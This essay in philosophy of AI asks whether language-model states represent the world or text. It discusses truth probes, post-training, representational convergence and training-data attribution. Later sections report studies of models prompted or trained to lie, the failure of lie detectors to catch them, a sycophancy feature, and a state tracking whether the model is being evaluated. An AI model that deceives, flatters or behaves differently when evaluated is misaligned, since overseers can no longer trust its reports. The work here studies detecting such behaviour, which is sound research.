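Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that a language model represents a class of appropriate text constructed by its makers, rather than the world directly or the structure of language. Developers start constructing this class before pre-training, when they remove duplicates, texts with blacklisted words and low-quality pages. Some judge a page's quality by its similarity to trusted sources such as Wikipedia. Developers later add people's ratings of the model's answers. So even in pre-training the standard isn't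 simply what people write, and the contrast with post-training is less sharp than it first appears.

Ruyant asks what a whole model represents to the people who use it. A map of Lisbon represents Lisbon even if a tourist tries to use it in Brussels, because there are norms for using it properly. He concludes that talking to a chatbot amounts to taking part in a fiction. That could be true even if some of the chatbot's inner states are about real things. A novel set in Warsaw describes events that never happened, but its descriptions of the city can still be about Warsaw.

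### The same states, used differently

The post-training argument also assumes that later training selects states for their accuracy. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) examines what post-training changes in six models with 4 to 12 billion weights. It compares each base model, which has had only pre-training, with its post-trained version, using both probes and the models' own answers.

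One task was to judge paired statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," which is true because Bokaro is in India. Probes could separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, before and after post-training. But several base models made poor use of this information in their answers, and post-training corrected this. To locate the change, Laubrock copied activations from one version of a model into the other. By the middle layers, the improvement came from the activations for the words after the statement, where the model prepares its answer. In earlier layers, the activations for the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models he traced.

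This suggests that most of the states that carry the information existed before post-training, which changed how the model used them. The argument from post-training could still hold, because an old trait can gain a function when it begins to survive for a new reason. Feathers, for example, may first have kept animals warm and only later helped them fly. But the choice between theories of content becomes more important. If a state's consumer fixes its content, as Millikan thinks, post-training could change what the state is about by changing what the rest of the model does with it. If content instead depends on how the model produces the state, as on a theory like Neander's, pre-training would already have settled most of that content.

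Post-training had the opposite effect on the other main task, in which Laubrock asked the models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, and so did simple counts of words and word pairs. The models' answers did not, and post-training made them worse, lowering their *d′* by 0.34 on average. This score is 0 for guessing and negative for a judge who tends to rank the texts the wrong way round. The developers of three of the models had released versions from each stage. In two of these, OLMo 2 and Apertus, the fall on textbook summaries came when the model learned to imitate example answers. The later stages, which used preferences or other rewards, usually added little.

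Imitation uses the same kind of loss as pre-training, since it trains the model to match the tokens of an example. So if imitation accounts for much of the effect of post-training, Butlin's challenge applies to post-training as well. A defender can answer that people choose the examples partly for accuracy.

But accurate examples may not be enough either. Laubrock trained a base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of who had written a news text. Its answers improved for newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but for chat messages it now tended to mistake people for AIs and AIs for people. It had apparently learned to use features that go with AI authorship in news but with human authorship in chats. Every label was true, yet training favored a feature of the text over the fact that the labels recorded. The same problem arises with the frog,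 where rewarding a response to flies can produce a response to small dark things.

### Separating the facts from the word patterns

Williams proposes a test that would address the main weakness of the experiments on maps. It requires cases where the facts and the word patterns come apart. "Australia" may occur with "Sydney" more often than with Canberra, its capital, and "Nigeria" may occur with "Lagos" more often than with Abuja. The test would then go as follows:

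1. Find a layer where the model's states for countries and cities match both the real capitals and the word patterns to some extent.
2. Change the activations so that they match the real capitals more closely, while keeping their match with the word patterns the same.
3. Do the reverse, improving only the match with the word patterns.
4. Compare how much each change improves the model's performance. Weakening each match should show the same difference in the other direction.

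What counts as better performance depends on the model's training. For a model with only pre-training, Williams would measure the probability it gives to the words people actually write. For a model trained to be accurate, he would measure how often its answers are true. If a pre-trained model predicted text better when its states matched the real capitals, this would be good evidence that it uses those facts to predict text.

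The word patterns in such a test would have to be more than counts of which names occur together. Most people who write "The capital of Australia is" go on to write "Canberra", so a model could get this right by following text alone. A stricter test would use questions where what people usually write is false, as in the story about Poland. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested models' answers this way in 2021, using 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The best model answered truthfully 58 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for people, and larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. Those models are long out of date, but the result fits Williams's view of pre-training, since a model that predicts text better should also be better at predicting people's mistakes. The result doesn't show whether a model that repeats a misconception also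 has a state that matches the facts.

No published experiment appears to have run Williams's whole test on a model's inner states. Laubrock's negated statements come closer than most, because they reverse the usual link between truth and familiar word pairs. "Bokaro" probably occurs with "India" more often than with "China", but "The city of Bokaro is not in India" is the false statement. A model that judged statements only by how well the names go together would choose wrongly, so the repaired answers must depend on something more. But a probe trained on these statements could succeed by treating an unfamiliar pair as a sign of truth. Williams's test also requires varying the match with the facts separately from the match with the word patterns, which Laubrock did not do.

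## Can inspecting the finished weights settle content?

Researchers could carry out almost all of Williams's test on a finished model. But they would also need to know whether training had rewarded probable text or accurate answers, because that determines what counts as better performance. If content depends on history, inspection always has a limit of this kind:

1. What a model's states are about depends partly on their history.
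2. Two models can have identical weights but histories that differ in ways that affect content.
3. Any test that uses only the weights gives the same results for both models.
4. So no such test can show, by itself, what a model's states are about.

Using only the weights, researchers can still test a model thoroughly by running it on any input, recording every activation and changing any of them. Both models perform the same calculations, so all the results will match. Line 2 is true of chance-made copies and, on many theories, of models trained on the same text in different worlds. Internalists reject line 1, so the argument should persuade only people who think history matters to content.

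Inspecting the weights can still provide evidence about their past. A doctor who examines a red bump can be nearly certain that it is a mosquito bite because she knows what usually causes such bumps, though she can't prove it, since a surgeon could have made an identical mark. Similarly, anyone who finds a fluent model can safely assume that it didn't arise by accident. A small model might have a billion weights of 16 bits each, and the chance that random bits would match it is one in 2 to the power of 16 billion. But if several plausible histories would have produced the same file, inspecting the file can't show which one occurred.

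Even the full history may not be enough to settle content, because people with different theories of content can draw different conclusions from the same history, as Millikan and Neander do about the frog. So an inspector may lack both facts about the past and a theory of content, and measuring the weights in more detail would provide neither.

### What probes and interventions establish

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions that many philosophers place on representation and turns them into tests:

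- **Information:** the activations carry information about some feature.
- **Use:** the model uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation can misrepresent the feature.

Millière and Buckner explain the tests using the example of a subject's grammatical number. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is", because the subject is "keys", although "cabinet" is closer to the verb.

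Researchers test for information by training a probe to tell from the activations whether the subject is singular or plural, then trying it on new sentences. If both kinds of subject are equally common, learning the subject's number removes one bit of uncertainty, so a probe with an average loss of 0.1 bits would show that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about grammatical number. The probe has to be simple because activations preserve nearly everything in the input, and a powerful classifier might compute the number itself.

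To test whether a model uses information about grammatical number, researchers remove that information and leave everything else unchanged. Suppose the model gave "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent before the removal. If each now gets 50 percent, the model was probably using the information. If the probabilities become 99 percent for "was" and 1 percent for "were", the intervention has changed the tense instead, and the result doesn't show whether the model was using information about number.

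The third test uses a case in which the model mistakenly writes "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" and the probe classifies the activation as singular. Researchers shift the activation towards plural, again changing as little else as possible. If the model now writes "are", a misrepresentation of number probably caused the mistake.

In practice, it is hard to change only one feature, because one activation carries information about many features and nobody can list them all to check that the others stayed the same. A common shortcut is to copy in the activation from a different sentence with a plural subject. Harding objects that this assumes the copied activation represents number correctly, which is part of what the researchers wanted to find out. She also accepts that if two features always go together in the training data, there may be no fact about which of them the model represents.

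A more basic problem is that the researchers supply the standard of correctness. They decide both that the activation should match the subject's actual number and what counts as success at the task. Harding specifies the task in advance so that people with different theories of content can use her tests. Millière and Buckner conclude that the first two tests can't show that a state is the kind of thing that can be correct or incorrect. The third test can identify errors only once a theory of content says what the state is supposed to be about.

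Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, similarly holds that a theory of content must allow for the possibility of error, but not that this possibility determines content. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third criterion and objects that tying representation to a particular task makes claims about representation less general. Dropping the criterion seems reasonable if the aim is only to find states that carry information and affect behavior. But without a standard of error, the remaining tests can't distinguish a state that is wrong about one thing from a state that is right about another.

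It is easy to agree on a standard for grammatical number, because the sentence itself determines whether its subject is plural, but much harder to agree on one for truth.

### A direction labeled "true"

Researchers have found directions in many models' activations that separate true statements from false ones. One simple method is to subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Suppose each activation has just two numbers, and the averages are (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. The direction is then (2, −1). To score a statement, we multiply its two numbers by 2 and −1 and add the results. The averages score 5 and 0, so we can count anything above the midpoint, 2.5, as true. A new statement with the activation (2.5, 1) scores 4, so it counts as true. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) finds a similar direction for correct answers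 from only fifty labeled examples.

A label doesn't show what a direction represents. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is sycophantic. Chalmers points out that one can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. Likewise, a direction can separate true statements from false ones without representing them as true or false.

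The direction might instead track what people commonly write or what raters approve. To tell these possibilities apart, we need statements that they would classify differently. The table uses the earlier story in which Poland has moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard.

| Statement | True? | Do people commonly write it? | Would raters approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
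| "Paris is not in Australia." | Yes | Hardly ever | Yes |
| A popular myth that the raters recognize as false | No | Yes | No |
| "The capital of Poland is Warsaw." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The capital of Poland is Kraków." | Yes | No | No |

Early probes did badly on statements like the second one. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. They trained probes on activations from Meta's LLaMA model, using true and false statements about cities, animals and other subjects. The probes were right about 81 to 83 percent of the time on scientific facts, a subject they weren't trained on. On negated versions of such facts, they were right only 37 to 41 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Even after Levinstein and Herrmann added the positive versions and 550 negated statements about companies to the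 training data, accuracy on the negated facts reached at most 60 percent. The probes had probably learned some feature that happened to correlate with truth in the training examples.

Part of the explanation may be that researchers looked in the wrong layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of several models on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In a Llama model with 32 layers, the probes classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4. But between layers 4 and 10 they got negated statements almost exactly backward, scoring the true ones as false. This problem went away in the middle layers.

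A direction that tracks whether names are associated would produce the same reversal, because "Paris" and "Australia" aren't associated even in a true sentence saying that Paris is not in Australia. So directions labeled "true" could track a pattern of words in one layer and something closer to truth a few layers later. Even the later directions worked less well for statements that take several steps to check, such as a count of how many of five cities are in Germany, and they changed when the prompt asked the model to judge whether the statement was correct.

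*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how much of a probe's success the wording of the test statements could explain. In one comparison, the training statements were about cities, with and without negation, and the test statements were negated translations from Spanish. A classifier that used only the wording scored 50 percent, the same as guessing, while published probes for two Llama 2 models scored 96 and 99 percent. In another comparison, the training statements said that one number is larger than another, and the test statements said that one is smaller. The wording classifier scored 0 percent, and the published probes scored 7 percent for the smaller model and 55 percent for the larger.

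The translation result shows that some probes detect much more than wording. But the wording classifier uses only the statements, not the huge collection of text the model learned from, so this comparison can't rule out that the probes detect patterns of word use the model picked up in pre-training. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) trains probes to separate likely from unlikely continuations of text that states no facts, then applies them to true and false statements. These probes detect plausibility, so to the extent that they also pick out true statements, plausibility and truth overlap in those tests.

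The last two rows of the table are the hardest to test. People label the test statements, so any mistake that everyone shares will also appear in the labels. Researchers could train a model on old text and test it on facts discovered later. Suppose the direction still scores the old, false view as true. The state is then wrong if it is about the world, but right if it is about what people write. The result fits both descriptions, so researchers would need a theory of content to decide between them.

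To apply a history-based theory, we need to know why training produced the direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) give one possible explanation in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a very small model on data in which true statements tended to occur with other true ones, and false with false. The model first memorized individual facts. Much later it learned to separate true statements from false ones, which helped it predict what came next. For example, if a passage begins by saying that Paris is in Peru, a model should assign a lower probability to the passage going on to say that Rome is in Italy.

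On a theory like Millikan's, we next ask what had to be true for this separation to help. The writer may have had to be reliable about the world, or may only have had to agree with the passages the model had memorized. When many writers share a mistake, agreement predicts the next words better than reliability does. So this history slightly favors the view that the direction is about agreement with other text, although the two conditions usually occur together.

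### Does the model use what the probe finds?

According to Millière and Buckner, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2024 that a belief-like state should track the truth, be logically consistent, be readable by the same method across topics and guide the model's output. Recent truth directions do well on the first condition and moderately on the next two. The fourth needs a separate test, because a model may make poor use of information that a probe can read, as some of Laubrock's base models did.

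A direction that met all four conditions could be the basis of a lie detector, which would show when a model prints something it represents as false. But such a detector can succeed for the wrong reason. If a model is told to lie and has only two answers to choose from, the correct answer is always the one it didn't give. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), a probe that could simply read the model's output and reverse it scored 0.985. The paper then used questions with more than two answers, so that reversing the output no longer gave the correct one, and trained the probe only on honest answers before testing it on dishonest ones. The probe did no better than chance, but a different method, which compared the possible answers, still worked.

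Researchers also need models that really believe the opposite of what they print, which requires some way to identify a model's beliefs. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, found in *Did you lie?* that models trained for this purpose often lack the opposing belief, which makes earlier results hard to interpret. They tested four detectors on 31 models prompted to lie, and all four did better on more capable models. They then tested the detectors on models trained to say the opposite of what they apparently believed. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. The only one that still did well used the model's written reasoning, partly because the researchers had favored test models whose beliefs were visible in that reasoning. They concluded that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

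### Comparing models with each other

Truth probes depend on people's labels, but researchers can compare two models without any labels. In an invented example, an image model's activations have a similarity of 0.8 for photographs of a cat and a dog, and 0.1 for photographs of a cat and a car. For captions of the same photographs, a language model's similarities are 0.7 and 0.2. The two models' activations contain different numbers, but in both models the cat is closer to the dog than to the car. Kernel alignment compares such similarities over many inputs.

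Landau and Keren discuss a much-debated use of this measure. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that alignment grew as models became larger and better, even between language models and image models. They proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models converge because they are all approximating the structure of one underlying reality.

In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues challenged the evidence by proving that larger models have more opportunities to match by accident, so some of the reported growth may reflect size alone. Many of the effects disappeared when they corrected for this. A more modest match remained, which they took to show that models converge on local structures useful for their tasks.

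Landau and Keren argue that even a real match wouldn't show what either model's states are about. The disjunction problem would remain, because two models that both mistook horses for dogs in poor light could match perfectly. The Earth and Twin Earth models are a more extreme case, since all their numbers match but their words may refer to different liquids. Two models also don't need to match inside to share content. Levinstein and Herrmann quote the philosopher W. V. Quine's comparison to bushes that gardeners trim into the same elephant shape, although the twigs inside grow quite differently.

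A match can still be good evidence that the models have picked up information from a common source. Peculiarities of English grammar would have little influence on a model trained only on photographs. If that model arranges animals the way a language model does, a natural explanation is that both reflect similarities among the animals themselves. But people's habits could also explain the match, because people decide what to photograph and what to write about. Landau and Keren suggest asking how the matching activations affect each model's performance, which leads back to Harding's second criterion.

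### Doing without the past

Internalists can avoid the argument by denying that content depends on history, and Chalmers offers them a research program. He wants a "thought log" that would list a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, then a judgment, with 0.8 confidence, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A list of active concepts would not be enough, because *kill* and *humans* could both be active whether the system is representing that it should kill humans or that it should not. The log would also need to record whether the system believes a proposition, wants it to be true or is only supposing it.

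The program builds on a problem David Lewis posed in 1974, which was to work out what a man named Karl believes, wants and means from all the physical facts about him. Chalmers replaces the physical facts with computational ones, including the system's history, and also allows for relevant facts about its surroundings. So the most prominent plan for working out what a model thinks doesn't rely on the weights alone.

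Chalmers considers the objection that, if externalism is right, a model's attitudes depend on more than what is inside it. He gives three replies. Researchers can add facts about the surroundings to their evidence, though it may be unclear which facts matter, and some may be unknown. They can look only for narrow content. Or they can replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here", since such descriptions usually explain behavior just as well.

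The second reply deals with the twin models, which have the same narrow content, but it doesn't show whether the direction labeled "true" is about truth or about what people write. If all content were narrow, the model's present structure would settle this, but nobody has a complete theory for working out the answer from that structure. Chalmers admits this and calls it "tricky" to say whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, though he thinks that models can at least represent the world's structure. Some of the theories he considers would also make content depend on history, because they identify what a state represents by what it correlated with during training.

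Millière and Buckner mention another theory that leaves out past selection, which Buckner published in 2021. It says that a state is about whatever the system's own error correction tends to make it a better indicator of. This suits an animal that is still learning, but a finished file of weights has no error correction of its own, so its content would depend on what training program someone ran on it next. Two identical files could then differ in content because one was about to learn from raters and the other from more text. So even a theory that doesn't depend on the past can require facts from outside the weights.

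Pragmatists go further than Chalmers. They hold that a model believes that Paris is in France if crediting it with that belief is part of the best explanation of what it does, and that there is no further fact to discover. Millière and Buckner attribute a strong version of this view to a later paper by Cappelen and Dever, who start from the everyday observation that chatbots answer questions. They think answering a question makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions, so our reasons for saying that a chatbot answers are also reasons for crediting it with beliefs.

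This view handles identical models easily, because whatever best explains one model's behavior in given surroundings will also best explain the other's. It also fits Richmond's thought experiment, in which scientists can explain how Swampman gets home without knowing where he came from. But two interpretations can predict the same behavior. We could explain why a model prints "Warsaw" by saying that it believes Warsaw is the capital of Poland, or that it believes people write that Warsaw is the capital.

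A pragmatist can reply that the first interpretation is simpler. It also explains why the model tells a visitor who wants to see the parliament to go to Warsaw, without mentioning writers at every step. This is a good reason to prefer it for most of the model's output. But when a model repeats a popular myth, what people write explains the answer better than the facts do. So the best interpretation may differ between the model's internal states, and the model's training is often the best evidence for choosing one. A pragmatist can study training for this reason without holding that it is part of what gives the states their content.

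### Investigating the past

Training can leave much better records than evolution did. Developers can save checkpoints of a model's weights during training and compare them later. In 2023, Stella Biderman and colleagues released Pythia, a set of 16 language models with 154 checkpoints each, along with the training text in the order the models received it. Researchers can use such records to find out when a state appeared and what the model could do afterward that it couldn't do before. Laubrock cites a 2026 study of a state that tracks whether someone is evaluating the model. The state already existed after pre-training, and training the model to imitate example answers made it stronger.

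Checkpoints can also narrow down explanations of a truth direction. Laubrock's probes could read truth from models that had only been pre-trained, so raters' approval in post-training can't have created the direction. Raters might still have influenced it indirectly, if the pre-training text included chatbots' answers. Their approval could also be part of the reason later training kept the direction, and on some theories, a feature's function depends on why it was kept.

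Influence estimates are about particular passages. They ask how an output would have changed if training had given one passage slightly more weight. For a single training step, we can estimate this by multiplying the slopes for the training passage by the slopes for a test passage, adding the results, and multiplying by the size of the step. In the earlier example, the sentence about the capital of France had slopes of −1.5 for "Paris" and 1.5 for "Rome", and the step size was 0.1. Now suppose that a differently worded test sentence gives the same model an activation of 1 instead of 2:

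1. Before the step, the model gives "Paris" a probability of about 0.37 after the test sentence, so the slopes are about −0.63 and 0.63.
2. The estimated improvement is 0.1 × (−1.5 × −0.63 + 1.5 × 0.63), or about 0.19.
3. When we actually take the step, the loss on the test sentence falls from about 1.01 to 0.83, an improvement of about 0.18.

In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used a more elaborate approximation on models with up to 52 billion weights. In the larger models, the most influential passages were more often related to the output by theme than by shared words. But a passage's influence fell almost to zero if its key phrases came in the opposite order. Researchers could in principle apply the same method to the score along a truth direction. If the most influential passages came from unusually reliable or unreliable writers, that would support the history Ravfogel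 and colleagues describe.

Other tools search the training text directly. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds passages that match parts of a model's answer word for word. If a model credits Peano with Gödel's proof, a search like this might find a web page that makes the same mistake. Someone could then trace the name from the page to its writer, and through the writer's sources back to Peano. But a match doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer, and a passage can influence an answer without sharing any phrase with it. Outsiders can use these methods fully only when developers publish their training text, which most leading companies don't do.

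Even complete training records would not distinguish the Earth model from its twin, because both would have the same checkpoints, the same passages in the same order and the same influence estimates. To tell the models apart, an investigator would have to trace the passages back to the people who wrote them and test the liquid those people called "water".
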